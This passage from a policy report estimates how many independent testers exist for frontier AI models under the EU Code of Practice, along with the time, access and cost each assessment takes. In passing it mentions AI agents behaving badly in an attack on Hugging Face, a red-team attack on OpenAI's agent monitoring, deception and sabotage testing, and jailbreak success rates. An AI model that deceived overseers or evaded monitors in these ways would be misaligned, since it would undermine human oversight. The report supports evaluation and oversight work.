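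| Wider assessment of companies | Frontier Risk Report, AI research at Anthropic | 2 |
| Incident investigation | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 1 |

Eight of the 13 appear in METR's *Updates*. The other five are the two Mythos assessments described in Anthropic's system cards; the Frontier Risk Report, covered in METR's *Progress Report* (2026); the incident investigation on METR's home page; and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was also very likely the unnamed outside tester in the summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, since the list of updates shows that METR published a summary of its own evaluation on the same day.

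The total depends on what counts as one project. The Frontier Risk Report covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so counting each company separately would raise the total to 16. Counting the report and METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring as one project would lower it to 12, since METR also used that test as evidence in the report.

The assessments also differ greatly in size. For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the risk report itself and called their work "relatively lightweight". For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and confidential information from four companies.

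OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations of a model from reviews of OpenAI's methods and from probing by subject experts. The Code requires an evaluation of the model, so METR's reviews of risk reports would probably not count. METR's 25 technical staff completed four pre-release assessments, or about one for every six people. If all 13 pieces of work count, the ratio is about one for every two. Neither ratio measures METR's maximum capacity, because METR chooses how to divide its time between testing and research.

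METR has been growing. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It has also hired researchers and turned contractors into full-time staff. Its list of updates, which is incomplete, shows two assessments of developers in 2025 and eight in 2026, but only two of those eight tested a new model before release.

This seems to be partly a deliberate choice. In its progress report, METR argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, similarly says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer "the important barrier for harm". The Code's main duty, however, applies when a model reaches the market. If the leading testers for loss of control would rather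 work at other times, extra funding may not produce many more of the tests that the Code requires. Developers also can't pay METR to test their models sooner, since it accepts free use of their models but no money.

### The other private testers

The next table covers the organisations that tested new frontier models in 2026 or have taken on related work. A zero means no known engagement, but some of these organisations may have tested models under confidentiality agreements or as subcontractors.

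| Organisation | Subject of its work | New models assessed in 2026 | Other recent work |
|---|---|---:|---|
| METR | Loss of control, including AI research ability | 4 | Nine other assessments |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | 2 | Evaluator at Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | 1 | Embedded assessor at OpenAI |
| Irregular | Cyber offence | 1 | – |
| Gray Swan | Safeguards | 1 | 78 reports from its own tests |
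| Center for AI Safety | Virology | 0 | Contribution to an Anthropic evaluation |
| Redwood Research | Monitoring of AI agents | 0 | Attack on OpenAI's monitoring, with METR |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | 0 | Embedded assessor at OpenAI |
| Accenture | – | 0 | Evaluator at Anthropic |
| Transluce | Effects on mental health | 0 | Chairs a forum of evaluators |

None of the engagements counted here involved FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, or EquiStamp, a company that builds and runs evaluations for others. Both have relevant skills and could add capacity.

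Gray Swan's output shows how much the type of test affects throughput. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 78 model reports based on 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models and measure how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Single attempts against Google's Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7% and 6.2% of the time on these two benchmarks.

Once a team has built such a benchmark, running it on another model takes little extra work. These tests shouldn't be counted as 78 engagements in the supply, because Gray Swan runs them on its own initiative when models come out, and they don't replace a pre-release study in which experts adapt their methods to one model. But they suggest that automation could let a small team cover many releases where standard tests are enough. METR may also help, because it has released the software it uses to run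 evaluations at scale, and at least one government unit can use it.

Longer placements inside companies have started to take up testers' time. Anthropic has brought six METR employees into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six are technical staff, they make up nearly a quarter of the 25. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI's earlier promise of employee-level access.

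METR, Apollo and SecureBio have taken on work inside companies this autumn, and they account for seven of the nine private engagements on new models. Staff working inside a company may still be able to help assess its next release, but someone with access to OpenAI's confidential systems may not be free to work on a Google model the following month.

### An estimate of the testing workforce

The estimate below covers the five private organisations with a documented engagement on a new model in 2026. It assumes that SecureBio, Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan each have 10 to 30 technical staff. METR has 25, which is within that range, but a commercial company such as Irregular could be larger.

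| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| METR's technical staff | 25 | 25 | Published, undated |
| Technical staff at the other four | 40 | 120 | Assumed, 10 to 30 each |
| Total | 65 | 145 | Sum |
| Share of working time spent testing | 1/3 | 1/2 | Assumed, based on METR's 2026 credits |
| Full-time equivalents | 22 | 73 | Product |

The largest source of uncertainty is the number of technical staff at the other four organisations. Headcounts from them would improve the estimate more than a better figure for METR would. The share of time that staff spend on tests matters almost as much, and METR may be a poor guide to it, because a company that makes its money from testing probably spends more of its time on tests than a research non-profit does.

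The total also doesn't show how specialised the work is, since cyber testers can't stand in for biology testers. And an organisation can't assign its most experienced people to every project at once. Beth Barnes, for example, contributed both to METR's capability tests and to its review of Anthropic's risk report.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute assessed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 2026, making it one of the most active testers in the public record. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5 in 2025. Both belong to a network of government institutes that also includes the EU and seven other members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The other members could in principle add testing capacity, but only the British and American institutes appear in the system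 cards discussed above.

| Government tester | Technical staff | Subject of its published tests | Known engagements on new models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| UK AI Security Institute | – | Cyber offence, misaligned behaviour, monitoring | 2 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | Two of the Code's four risks, for GPT-5 | 0 |

The workforce estimate leaves both out. The British institute is probably large compared with the private testers, since it covers several risks and funds outside work, including METR's. Counting it could raise the total considerably.

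Either body could serve as an independent external evaluator if it meets the Code's conditions. Neither depends on a developer for income, so each should pass the independence test more easily than a company the developer pays. The AI Security Institute wrote in an older post that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. This is not an obstacle, because under the Code the evaluator evaluates the model and the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable.

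Access is a bigger problem. Government institutes test unreleased models by agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been less willing to give the British institute access. The Code doesn't oblige either company to choose the British institute, and neither institute has to accept a request. Government priorities may also limit what an institute can offer. If ministers want more work on military uses of AI, for example, the institute can't promise a provider that it will test for harmful manipulation in time for a launch.

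The Code's definition of independence concerns dependence on the developer, but an American government body could also have political reasons to protect an American company from a European regulator. The AI Office could address this by asking how the institute reached its conclusions and whether it was free to publish them. Excluding government bodies altogether would remove some of the most experienced testers.

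### The AI Office's proposed scoring system

On July 15, 2026, the AI Office presented draft requirements for external evaluators at an online workshop. It had selected 20 organisations to take part, and experts from 19 of them attended. On October 21, the European Commission published a report on the workshop.

The 20 organisations are an imperfect measure of how many qualified testers there are. The European Commission accepted applicants for their experience with evaluations, their "thought leadership" on evaluation governance, or both, so a policy institute that had never tested a model could qualify. The call was also open for only nine days, from June 12 to June 21, so some capable testers may have missed it.

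The Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, along the lines of the Code's conditions. Participants responded positively overall but raised some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office says this is its current view, which may change as the field develops.

Suppose all 20 organisations applied to be evaluators and had to pass separate tests of expertise, financial independence and managerial independence. If 80% passed each test and the results were unrelated, about ten would pass all three (20 × 0.8³). If 60% passed each test, about four would (20 × 0.6³). In practice, the results would be related, because an organisation that depends on a developer for money may also be open to its influence in other ways. If the same organisations failed every test, 16 would remain in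 the first case and 12 in the second. These pass rates are illustrative, but they show that moderately strict tests can remove most of a small pool when organisations must pass all of them.

The effect also depends on whether a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. An evaluator that scores nine out of ten for expertise and four for financial independence would pass if the Office required an average of six, but fail if it required at least five on each. A minimum score seems safer for independence, since expertise is of little use if the developer controls the conclusions. The Office could be more flexible about expertise and let organisations with different strengths work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia for this purpose.

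Even fewer testers cover each individual risk. The next table lists only private testers with a documented engagement on a new model in 2026.

| Risk | Private testers | Number left if one fails |
|---|---|---:|
| Weapons | SecureBio, for biological risks | 0 |
| Cyber offence | Irregular | 0 |
| Loss of control | METR, Apollo Research | 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | None known | 0 |

Some organisations could qualify through older or unpublished work, so a zero in the table does not prove that no qualified tester exists. For its January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the European Commission asks how it could account for confidential projects when judging an evaluator's record. A system that considered only public reports would favour METR and SecureBio over a company whose clients insist on secrecy. The Commission also asks whether public qualification tiers could be useful and who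 should grade evaluators.

New testers need experience with frontier models to qualify, but developers mostly give early access to organisations that already have that experience. Tiered qualification could help if it let new organisations start with simpler tests or work under a qualified tester. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation programme, with different levels and specialities, and call for rapid growth in the number of auditors.

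The Code's information security condition could rule out more testers, or at least make them more expensive to run. METR (2026) reported two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, and it has since increased its spending on security. Security scoring should not penalise organisations for publishing such reports, because those with worse security might stay silent.

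Strict scoring could reduce outside testing, because the Code exempts providers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. If the AI Office disqualified Irregular, for instance, a provider might find no other cyber evaluator in time and release its model without an outside test. Lenient scoring could let a provider choose a weak or compliant tester and claim to have met its duty. A sensible compromise would be to set firm rules on independence from the start and raise the required level of expertise as more organisations gain experience.

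### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Testers have tried to set their own standards. Transluce, a non-profit, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

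Under AEF-1's two independence conditions, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone doing the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, sets broader conditions for evaluators who work inside a company:

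- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
- Developers should bring in several organisations with expertise in different risks.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with limited redactions.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive them.
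- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

The rule on other significant business would affect commercial testers most. Irregular, Gray Swan and Accenture might each have to turn down some contracts with a developer in order to evaluate it. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Since Anthropic chooses the evaluators, it also decides whether they meet this rule.

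On December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that AEF-1 leaves large conflicts of interest open. His main objections are:

- The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers.
- A competitor could control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator disclosed any ownership stake.
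- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are too weak.
- Evaluators may soften their findings because they want the developer to invite them back.
- Donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman's evidence for the first objection is strong. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked for both. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but a less open evaluator could give the same checklist answer without mentioning such talks.

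For the second, Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI has chosen as an embedded assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. The Code seems to have the same gap, since it defines independence in terms of dependence on the signatory being assessed and its associates. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

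The Forum's closest thing to a reply came before this critique, when people involved in the project responded to an earlier post by Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1 as their answer on independence. In its September letter, the Forum also accepts that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective. Neither statement addresses the specific gaps.

Closing most of these gaps would not greatly reduce the number of testers. The rules that Bak-Coleman cites as models mainly require disclosure or bar people with conflicts of interest from particular decisions. A tester who used to work at OpenAI could still assess Google or Anthropic. A long ban on former employees would reduce the number of testers far more, because people who have worked at a frontier developer are among the few with suitable experience. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for moves in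 both directions. The length of those periods would determine how many testers remain available.

Evaluators that charge fees depend on developers, and those that take donations depend on donors who may own shares in the developers. Government money avoids both problems but concentrates power in one funder. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to developers. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers in the hope of being chosen again. But neutral assignment only works if there are several qualified organisations to choose from, and in some fields, such as cyber offence, there may be only one or two.

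### The AI Office's own staff

The unit that enforces the rules for systemic-risk models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit oversees nine to 13 providers, the most that the earlier count of signatories and non-signatories supports, it has about three or four people for each.

Some of those people have to read Model Reports, write requests for information and handle legal disputes, so they can't all test models. If a third of them did, the lowest share assumed for the private testers, the Office would have 12 testers. That would be enough to check some of the providers' results, but probably not to repeat the tests for every new model and risk.

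The Office already pays METR to advise it on methods for assessing loss of control, and this contract provides a small part of METR's income. The contract gives the Office expertise it may lack, but it uses some of the same people who assess models for developers. Hiring METR's staff directly would also strengthen the Office without increasing the number of people able to test frontier models.

### Why AI assurance figures are much larger

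Figures for the wider "AI assurance" workforce greatly overstate the supply of frontier model testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for everything from checks on simple systems with a well-defined use to tests of complex models. A company that audits hiring software under New York City's 2021 law fits that description. Its staff may know employment law and statistics well but be unable to tell whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

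Attendance lists and membership figures are a poor measure of testing capacity, because the count falls quickly as the definition of a tester narrows. More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's evaluation workshop in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission's network of evaluation experts includes research institutions, companies and public bodies. The July 2026 workshop had 20 selected organisations, and only five private testers have a documented engagement on a new frontier model this year. These three groups are not stages of one selection process, so the falling numbers don't mean that organisations failed a test.

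The Forum's letter has the same limitation. It had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by Transluce's later count, but they include professors, policy researchers and heads of advocacy groups, all signing in a personal capacity.

General assurance staff could do the routine parts of audits, which would leave specialists more time to test models. Turning an ordinary auditor into a specialist would take much longer, because it requires technical training and practice on models that few outsiders can access before release.

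## How much time, access and money one assessment takes

An outside assessment of one model for one risk takes about 12 person-weeks (weeks of full-time work by one person) if three people work for the 20 business days that the Code of Practice treats as suitable in most cases. Three recent projects with published staffing took between 3 and 28 person-weeks. Testers who assess a model just before its release often get less time than the Code suggests. In one project, the computing power probably cost several times as much as the staff.

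### What the Code requires developers to provide

Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, lists what an evaluation team should receive. Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent external evaluators. A developer must provide:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
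- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results
- time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results
- enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- adequate staffing, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is

The 20 business days are an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, not a fixed minimum. The right length depends partly on how new the method is, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a routine test, and an evaluator could ask for more time to try a new method.

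The figure also measures calendar time, so the amount of work depends on team size. Over 20 business days, two people put in 8 person-weeks and five people put in 20. The Code gives no team size, but it requires teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk area, such as biology or hacking. Few people have both at a high level, so one person would rarely be enough.

A developer may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate. This protects evaluators from developers who think they are better judges of how many staff are needed, but an evaluator that wants the work has a reason to say that a small team is enough.

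### What testers say they get

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Published records confirm that some testing periods are very short. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It is less clear that testing periods are getting shorter, since OpenAI gave testers two to three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra this autumn.

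Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how much anyone can send through it. Suppose four organisations share a connection, and each has tests that would take five days if it had the connection to itself. If they all start together, the tests take 20 days, so an evaluator with a ten-day window would finish only half of its tests.

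The third complaint is about the cost of harder tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Using it on 20 models would bring the cost down to $50,000 to $100,000 per model, but a flaw becomes much less useful to the test once the software's maker fixes it or the answers leak.

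One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws itself. This would be cheaper, but the test would contain only flaws that an existing model can find, so a better model might soon solve the whole test.

These testers have an interest in longer testing, which improves their research and brings in more income for those who charge. But they also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". METR acknowledges a similar pressure in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on an incident at OpenAI. METR staff knew that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their drafting decisions.

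Developers partly agree with testers about the resources an assessment needs. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, writes that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. It says assessors more commonly repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. The agreement that full replication takes substantial resources is fairly strong evidence, because developers would like assessments to be cheap while testers would like them to be thorough.

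The figure of 20 days has less independent support. Charnock and colleagues favour longer testing in their January paper, but they cite the Code for the number. They argue, reasonably, that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems but usually lack time to adapt methods or repeat failed tests. This doesn't show that 20 days is better than 15 or 30. Having several teams test the same model for different periods would help to settle this.

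Longer testing also raises the chance that the version tested differs from the one released, because the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 days. The developer must either freeze the model earlier, which delays the launch, or pay for a second round of testing on whatever changed.

### Access levels

To make the Code's vague wording on access more precise, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in their January paper.

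| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Limited view of internal calculations, and the ability to train the model further | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of internal calculations, and more control over further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

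They match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. On this reading, many new top models would need AL2, since the Code often calls for at least the state of the art.

Most outside testing appears to fall short of that. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a version of the model without its usual refusals, and to its written reasoning, as AL1. In nearly all the engagements described in recent system cards, testers had no deeper access to the model than this. If the AI Office adopted the AL2 reading, the number of assessments would stay the same, but each would require different work.

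Deeper access can save effort on some tests. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95). At AL2, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text and use those probabilities to calculate how likely a given answer is. This takes far fewer attempts, but it only works for answers the evaluator thought to check.

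Other AL2 and AL3 methods include training the model further to bring out hidden abilities and studying its internal calculations for signs that it is concealing something. Both take specialist skills and time to set up, so a team with only three days gets much less out of deeper access.

### Security for deeper access

A leak could do more damage when an evaluator has more access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a taskforce report supported by Google, compares six types of access with seven security risks, including model theft, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. According to the report, developers now restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google has an interest in strict controls, but both evaluators and developers took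 part in the workshops behind the report.

Many of the controls take time before testing starts. The Code requires background checks on contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters, and its rules on external evaluators' access do not waive them, so an AL3 evaluation could need vetted staff. If vetting took a month, a developer that began looking for an evaluator eight weeks before launch would not have time for a four-week public call, vetting and 20 days of testing. Evaluators that keep vetted staff ready would avoid the delay, which favours established organisations.

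Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled connection. They can also bring evaluators into their offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that working on site allows deeper access under tighter control, since evaluators can use company computers and leave sensitive material there. The developer then has to provide workspaces, devices and sometimes escorts, and the evaluator's staff can't easily work on anything else while they are on site.

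### From a bounded test to a company-wide audit

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit can give. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI. An external evaluation under the Code is closest to this level.

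AAL-2 is Brundage and colleagues' near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the whole company. Besides testing models, the auditor might interview staff and check governance records or how the company divides its computing power. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider both levels technically and organisationally unachievable for now.

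The levels are not defined in hours, but METR's recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of how effort grows. METR investigated one question, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29. That is about 28 person-weeks, more than twice the 12 for a 20-day test by three people. The METR team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use.

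Even this fell well short of full access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Negotiating and explaining redactions is part of the work, and probably takes longer when the evaluator has more access.

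An AAL-2 audit should cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. If each took as much work as METR's question about research speed, the audit would need about 112 person-weeks, or more than two people working for a year. The figure could be lower, because auditors can use the same interviews and documents for several kinds of risk, or higher, because each kind raises more than one question.

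A company-wide audit is also more like ongoing work than a one-time project. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want auditors to combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

### Person-weeks in recent assessments

The table converts recent work into person-weeks. The first three rows use published staffing figures. The next three cover tests of new models. The length of these tests is public but the team size is not, so the estimates are based on an assumed team of three. The row for the Code uses the same assumption.

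| Assessment | People | Time | Person-weeks |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| METR, Anthropic's internal monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research, incident at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site | 3.6 |
| METR, AI research at Anthropic | 2.5 | About 11 weeks | 28 |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | 3 (assumed) | 3 days | 1.8 |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 3 (assumed) | 10 business days | 6 |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 (assumed) | 15 weekdays | 9 |
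| The Code's suggested period | 3 (assumed) | 20 business days | 12 |

Most of these figures are probably too low, because they count only the time when testers had access or were on site. For the OpenAI incident, METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope on July 29, and METR published its report four weeks later. If all three investigators worked on it full-time throughout, the total would be 12 person-weeks instead of 3.6. Tests of new models also involve preparing questions and software beforehand, agreeing on contracts and writing up the results.

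Projects can also take longer than planned. The OpenAI investigation was supposed to take two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put together the data and then to provide more complete records. These return visits tripled the time on site. METR believes the extra data greatly strengthened the report. An evaluator with back-to-back projects could not have accepted those invitations without delaying another project.

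The UK AI Security Institute's output offers a partial check. It assessed 30 models in two years, or 15 a year, according to Hurel and colleagues. That rate can't be converted into person-weeks without knowing how many people worked on each model, and the institute may have spent months on some models and days on others.

Assessing one new model for one risk takes one organisation an estimated 6 to 20 person-weeks, with 12 as the central figure. The low end is three people for two weeks, which is close to what METR had with Mythos 5.1, and the high end is five people for the Code's 20 business days. The range excludes the work of inventing a new test, which an evaluator can spread over many models. It also assumes that the AI Office takes the 20-day guidance seriously. If three days is acceptable in practice, the same staff could complete several times as many assessments, but they would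 be much less likely to find problems that take effort to uncover.

### The cost in money

If a tester costs $200,000 to $400,000 a year, including overheads, and works 46 weeks, one person-week costs roughly $4,300 to $8,700. An assessment of 12 person-weeks then costs roughly $52,000 to $104,000. These annual costs are assumptions, and a specialist who could work for an AI company may cost more.

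Computing power can cost far more than investigators' time. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits during its six days on site, or around $22,000 per investigator per day. On the same salary assumptions, the credits were worth about 4 times as much as the investigators' time if one counts four weeks of work, or about 26 times as much if one counts only the days on site. Providing the credits probably cost OpenAI less than the price it charges customers.

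The investigators spent so much because they used AI models to search about 1,300 records of what AI agents had done. Many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), which was too much for people to read. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If each record contained 5 million tokens, one pass through all of them would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the second. Investigators may need dozens of passes as they refine their questions, so the higher limit could save days. METR got the higher limit only by asking for it, which supports the complaint about slow connections.

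An ordinary test of a new model should need less computing power than this investigation, but costs will probably rise as models take on longer tasks. The Code makes the developer responsible for an adequate computing budget. This allows small evaluators to keep operating, but it also lets a developer limit a test, without refusing it, by restricting that budget.

### Incident investigations and other claims on the same staff

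METR's two big projects at OpenAI and Anthropic together took at least 32 person-weeks, as much as two or three assessments of a new model for one risk. They overlapped in August, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The people working on them could not have run other tests at the same time, though METR did not necessarily turn any down as a result.

Incident investigations are especially hard to plan for, because nobody can book staff months ahead and the work is most useful if it starts at once. The OpenAI investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Three people working for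 three months would use 39 person-weeks, enough for three assessments at the central figure. A serious incident just before a busy month of launches could leave several models without a tester for loss of control.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a tentative plan for a similar exercise in late 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators inside every frontier company to investigate serious incidents. Evaluators stand to gain from such arrangements, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues convincingly that testing a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI incident, which arose much earlier in development.

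In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous work with a detailed public report at least every three months. They acknowledge that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing to do this. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic would use 115 person-weeks if it stayed at one developer for a full working year, enough for nearly ten assessments at the central figure.

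The real loss would be smaller if embedded staff also helped test new models. They would already have contracts and security clearance and know the company's systems well, so each test could start sooner. But they would still have to meet the Code's conditions for independence. Developers and evaluators could agree from the start that embedded teams will set aside time for each major launch.

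## How many assessments a year, and how many people they would need

The Code will probably generate demand for about 90 external evaluations in 2027, each covering one model and one risk, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 540. Carrying out 90 evaluations would take about 47 full-time testers. The five private organisations that assessed new frontier models in 2026 have an estimated 22 to 73, so they might have enough staff for 90 evaluations or less than half the number needed. These demand figures are original calculations, not published forecasts.

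### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many external evaluations the rules will generate each year. Kumar and Manning come closest, but they estimate the number of models rather than evaluations. They project 40 new models above the EU threshold in 2027. If each needed one outside test for each of the four risks, the total would be 160 tests. Many of those models will come from companies that haven't signed the Code or will qualify for an exemption. Kumar and Manning also warn that developers will offer some models only outside the EU, and that the rules could make large models less attractive to release. On the other hand, the total excludes upgrades to existing models.

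Market forecasts are even less useful. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, cites an estimate that the AI assurance market will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. That would pay for 2.7 to 5.3 million assessments a year at $52,000 to $104,000 each in staff costs, so the estimate clearly covers far more than frontier model testing.

### Three scenarios

The table applies the formula D = P × R × K × E.

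| Original calculation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Providers (P) | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Releases per provider (R) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Risks per release that need outside testing (K) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Evaluators per risk (E) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Assessments a year under the EU rules (D)** | **20** | **90** | **540** |
| Compelled by California and New York | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra assessments induced by California and New York | 0 | 0 | 10 |

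In the central scenario, six signatories each release three new models and three major upgrades a year. That makes 18 new models, close to the earlier estimate of 19 new top models. Each new model needs outside testing on all four risks, while each upgrade needs it on only one because most earlier results still apply. That gives 72 assessments of new models and 18 of upgrades a year.

The low scenario has five signatories with two new models each. The signatories show that half the risks qualify for the "similarly safe or safer" exemption, and none of their upgrades needs an outside test. This is possible but would be hard to defend while capabilities are advancing so quickly.

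The high scenario adds five non-signatories to seven signatories, assuming the five accept the AI Office's view that the Act itself calls for external evaluators. Each provider has three new models and three upgrades, with each upgrade tested on two risks. Each risk gets 2.5 evaluators, the average for GPT-5. A letter from the AI Evaluator Forum gives some support for using more than one. It asks companies to embed several organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ, which is most informative when at least two have studied the same risk. But the letter is about evaluators inside companies, and the Code can be satisfied with one evaluator per risk. Because all the inputs are high at once, 540 is better read as an outer limit than as a likely outcome.

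The weakest input in all three scenarios is K, because the share of exempt risks is an assumption.

### Why the US laws add so little

California and New York require disclosure but not testing, so they compel no assessments. The high scenario includes ten induced assessments, based on the earlier upper assumption of one extra test for each of ten large frontier developers.

One assessment can serve all three regimes. The developer can attach the outside team's report to its Model Report for the AI Office and summarise the same work in a system card for California and New York. An Illinois auditor could later use the assessment as evidence that the developer followed its own framework.

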